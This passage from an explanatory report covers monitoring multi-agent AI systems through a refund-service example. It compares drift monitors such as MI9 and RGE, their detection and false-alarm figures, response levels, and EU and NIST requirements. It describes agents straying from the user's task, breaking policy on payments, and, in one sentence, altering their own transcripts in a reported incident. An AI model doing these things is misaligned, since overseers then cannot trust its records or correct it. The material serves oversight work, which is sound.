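A fixed baseline can also trigger alarms for legitimate adaptation. When the shop starts selling electronics, the decision agent may need more tool calls per case and refuse more requests, and both changes could be right. In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues try to separate such changes from harmful drift by keeping a baseline for each goal an agent pursues. If the agent declares a new goal, the system adopts a new baseline only when the agent's behaviour fits it. The system treats a shift in behaviour without a change of goal as suspicious.

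This would help little in the refund service. The decision agent's goal never changes, so the move into electronics would look suspicious. The precedent loop would not look suspicious, for the same reason that an anomaly search would miss it.

Keeping different baselines for different indicators is more reliable. The shop can let the baseline for tool calls move after someone reviews the reason for the change. The limit on out-of-policy payments should stay at 2%, because a new range of products doesn't justify breaking the policy more often.

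### Patterns across agents and runs

A monitor that checks one agent at a time will miss failures that consist of many individually acceptable actions. *MI9* checks rules separately for each agent, although its design also includes joint restrictions for agents that break a shared policy together. In *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for financial firms, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) explain that such failures are missed because each agent's tests leave out how the other agents behave.

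Correlating runs can fill part of this gap. If 1,000 runs a day each have a one-in-1,000 chance of opening an unfamiliar folder, one such run is unremarkable. If the runs are independent, eight or more will open the folder on the same day only about once in 100,000 days, so eight visits in a day strongly suggest a common cause. That cause can be harmless, such as an error message that directs agents to the folder. In June 2026, the failure came after OpenAI's responders had connected the runs.

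A message graph adds information about who relied on whom. Each agent is a node, and an arrow runs from the sender of a message to its receiver. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use such graphs to estimate the chance that each agent has made a mistake. For one sender with error probability r,

log-odds of a receiver's error = c + (1 − r) · δ₀ + r · δ₁.

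Here c reflects the receiver's own output, δ₀ is the effect of the exchange if the sender was right, and δ₁ is its effect if the sender was wrong. The receiver tends to adopt the sender's mistake if δ₁ is positive and to correct it if δ₁ is negative. For example, if the decision agent's estimated error rate is 1% based on its own output alone, and the intake agent has a 30% chance of being wrong, then with δ₀ = 0 and δ₁ = 5 the estimate for the decision agent rises to 4.3%.

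The tests used three arrangements of four agents, all running on small Qwen3 models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a wrong final answer gets a higher risk score than a right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The method improved AUROC by about 0.05 over the baseline on average. For the smallest model on medical questions, AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.53, so messages barely helped where the other evidence was also poor.

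The method scores completed runs because it needs the receiver's response. But the formula does not require the outputs of later agents, so the shop could score the decision agent's approval before the payment agent acts on it.

Message graphs still leave out influence through shared state, because one decision can affect another through the note store without the agent sending a message. To capture this influence, the store must log who wrote each record and which later cases read it. Each case can then be a separate node, with arrows from the cases whose records it used.

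The shop can also use these logs to estimate b from live data, by plotting the error rate among audited cases against the share of bad approvals in the retrieved records and measuring the slope. Difficult cases could inflate the slope, as they could have for the database agent, so the shop should also replay some decisions with the bad records removed. Tracking b would let the shop detect a rise in it before the error rate had finished climbing.

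The same calculation applies to notes that agents leave for one another. If each note on a message board leads to an average of 1.2 new notes, the number of new notes per round grows about sixfold in ten rounds of replies. If the average is below one, the replies die out.

### How well tested monitors work

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, studied runs in which an agent used only legitimate tools but strayed from the user's task. They first tried to detect this from single steps, using nine measures such as the model's uncertainty. The best combination of measure and model reached an AUROC of 0.73. When a model instead scored whole runs on whether the agent had kept to its role, its goal and the available evidence, AUROC rose to 0.97–0.99 on the same runs.

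Those scores were calculated after the fact. For live use, they built a monitor called RGE, in which a model describes each step in a fixed format and ordinary code adds up the deviations. They tested it on runs built from benchmarks of computer use, financial documents and medical records. With the two larger models, its F1 score for detecting drift was above 93% on every benchmark. F1 combines the share of drifting runs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. RGE did less well on runs that looked consistent with the task but left parts of it undone or continued after it was complete.

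| Monitor | Tested on | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGuard | A demonstration on a bug-fixing agent | Not reported | Not reported |
| ProbGuard, driving, θ = 0.3 | Seven violations in a simulator | All seven | None on safe runs from six scenarios |
| MI9 | 1,033 synthetic scenarios | 99.81% of violations | 0.0121% of detections |
| RGE | Runs built from three benchmarks | F1 above 93% | At most 4.2%, if "benign coverage" means benign runs left unflagged |

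*MI9* reports the best-looking figures, but they are probably the least informative. Its false-positive rate is the share of detections that were false alarms, rather than the share of safe cases that were flagged, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt legitimate work. Language models also wrote the scenarios and generated the logs, and another instance judged the results. By the same measurements, *MI9* blocked only 58% of violations as they happened.

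A false-alarm rate of 4.2% for RGE would mean about 210 false alarms a day in the refund service. If one case in 100 drifted and RGE caught every one, four out of five alarms would still be false. At ten minutes per alarm, clerks would spend 35 hours a day checking the false ones. RGE would probably miss the precedent loop, because a decision agent that follows a bad precedent keeps to its role and goal and cites a real record.

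A badly calibrated threshold can overwhelm reviewers even when nothing has changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents and compared the agents' live reasoning with a baseline. They first set the threshold by measuring how much two halves of the baseline differed. With that threshold, the monitor flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk group.

Sample size caused the false flags, because an average over a few runs varies more than an average over many. The difference between two halves of the baseline, with 250 runs each, has a standard error of 0.09 standard deviations, while the difference between 50 live runs and all 500 baseline runs has one of 0.15. With a threshold set from the halves, ordinary variation in the smaller live sample looks like drift. When Narayanan and Nagaraj set the threshold with samples the same size as those in live use, the false flags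 disappeared and the monitor still flagged every agent that had drifted.

### Responding in steps

If every alarm shuts the service down, staff will soon switch the monitor off. Wang, Singhal and colleagues propose four levels of response, which the shop could apply as follows.

| Level | Response in the refund service |
|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The service keeps running, and clerks approve the riskiest refunds |
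| No new plans | The agents finish their current cases, and new ones wait for review |
| Restricted tools | The decision agent can read the note store but not write to it |
| Isolation | The agents continue in a simulation, where payments have no effect |

The third level suits the precedent loop best because it cuts the link that causes the loop. Bad records already in the store will still influence decisions, so clerks also have to remove them. Pausing the agents would stop the losses only during the pause and would leave the notes unchanged.

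Narayanan and Nagaraj use the dependency graph to decide which agents a response should affect. When one agent in their simulation failed its validation, the system blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. In the refund service, the payment agent depends on the decision agent, which depends on the intake agent, so a fault in the intake agent would stop the whole service.

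### Missing logs and private data

A monitor can work only with the events it receives. Wang, Singhal and colleagues note that some agent software exposes memory reads and plans, while other software exposes little more than tool calls. Gaps in the logs are worst when the faults that cause them also cause mistakes. Suppose tool crashes leave 5% of cases unlogged. If the agent errs in 20% of those cases and 1% of the rest, the monitor shows an error rate of 1% when the true rate is almost 2%.

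Late events also cause problems. The researchers claim that events arriving out of order can make their rule-checker miss violations but never raise a false alarm. Their bank-transfer rule seems to contradict this, because if a manager approved a transfer on time but the approval reached the log after 60 seconds, it would look as if the approval were missing.

A second record that the agents can't write to helps with both problems. The shop can compare its bank statement with the log every day, and any payment without a logged approval means either the log or the service has failed. A second record also defends against agents that alter their own transcripts, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

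Complete logs also raise a privacy concern, because refund cases contain names, addresses and sometimes health details. If the shop stored only the yes-or-no facts its indicators need, clerks could not audit a decision, and nobody could search old cases for failures the shop had not anticipated. A reasonable compromise is to keep those facts for every case and the full text for only a random sample, deleting that text after a few months. The shop also needs to link cases to find patterns across runs, which it can do with random identifiers instead of customers' names.

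### What regulators expect

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The refund service would probably not count as high-risk, but a service that assessed people's creditworthiness would.

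Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed the obligations for many high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

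Article 72 may apply sooner to some products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it and the duty to report serious incidents as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in products under Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices. The dates may differ because Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements. Makers of these products would be unwise to assume that they have until 2028.

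The article sets no detection delay, false-alarm rate or sample size. According to a summary by the Council of the EU, the 2025 Omnibus proposal would also have removed a prescribed, harmonised monitoring plan. That would have left more of the design to providers.

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a review that describes problems but sets no requirements. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The review divides monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how it serves its users, whether it is secure, whether it complies with rules, and what large-scale effects it has.

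They describe best practices and validated methods as "nascent". The difficulties they report include detecting drift, keeping logs across distributed infrastructure and capturing feedback between people and AI. It is still unclear how often to monitor and how much to rely on automated checks instead of human ones. None of the six categories deals specifically with agents that influence one another, so an organisation that followed the list could monitor every agent separately and still miss agents influencing one another through a message board.
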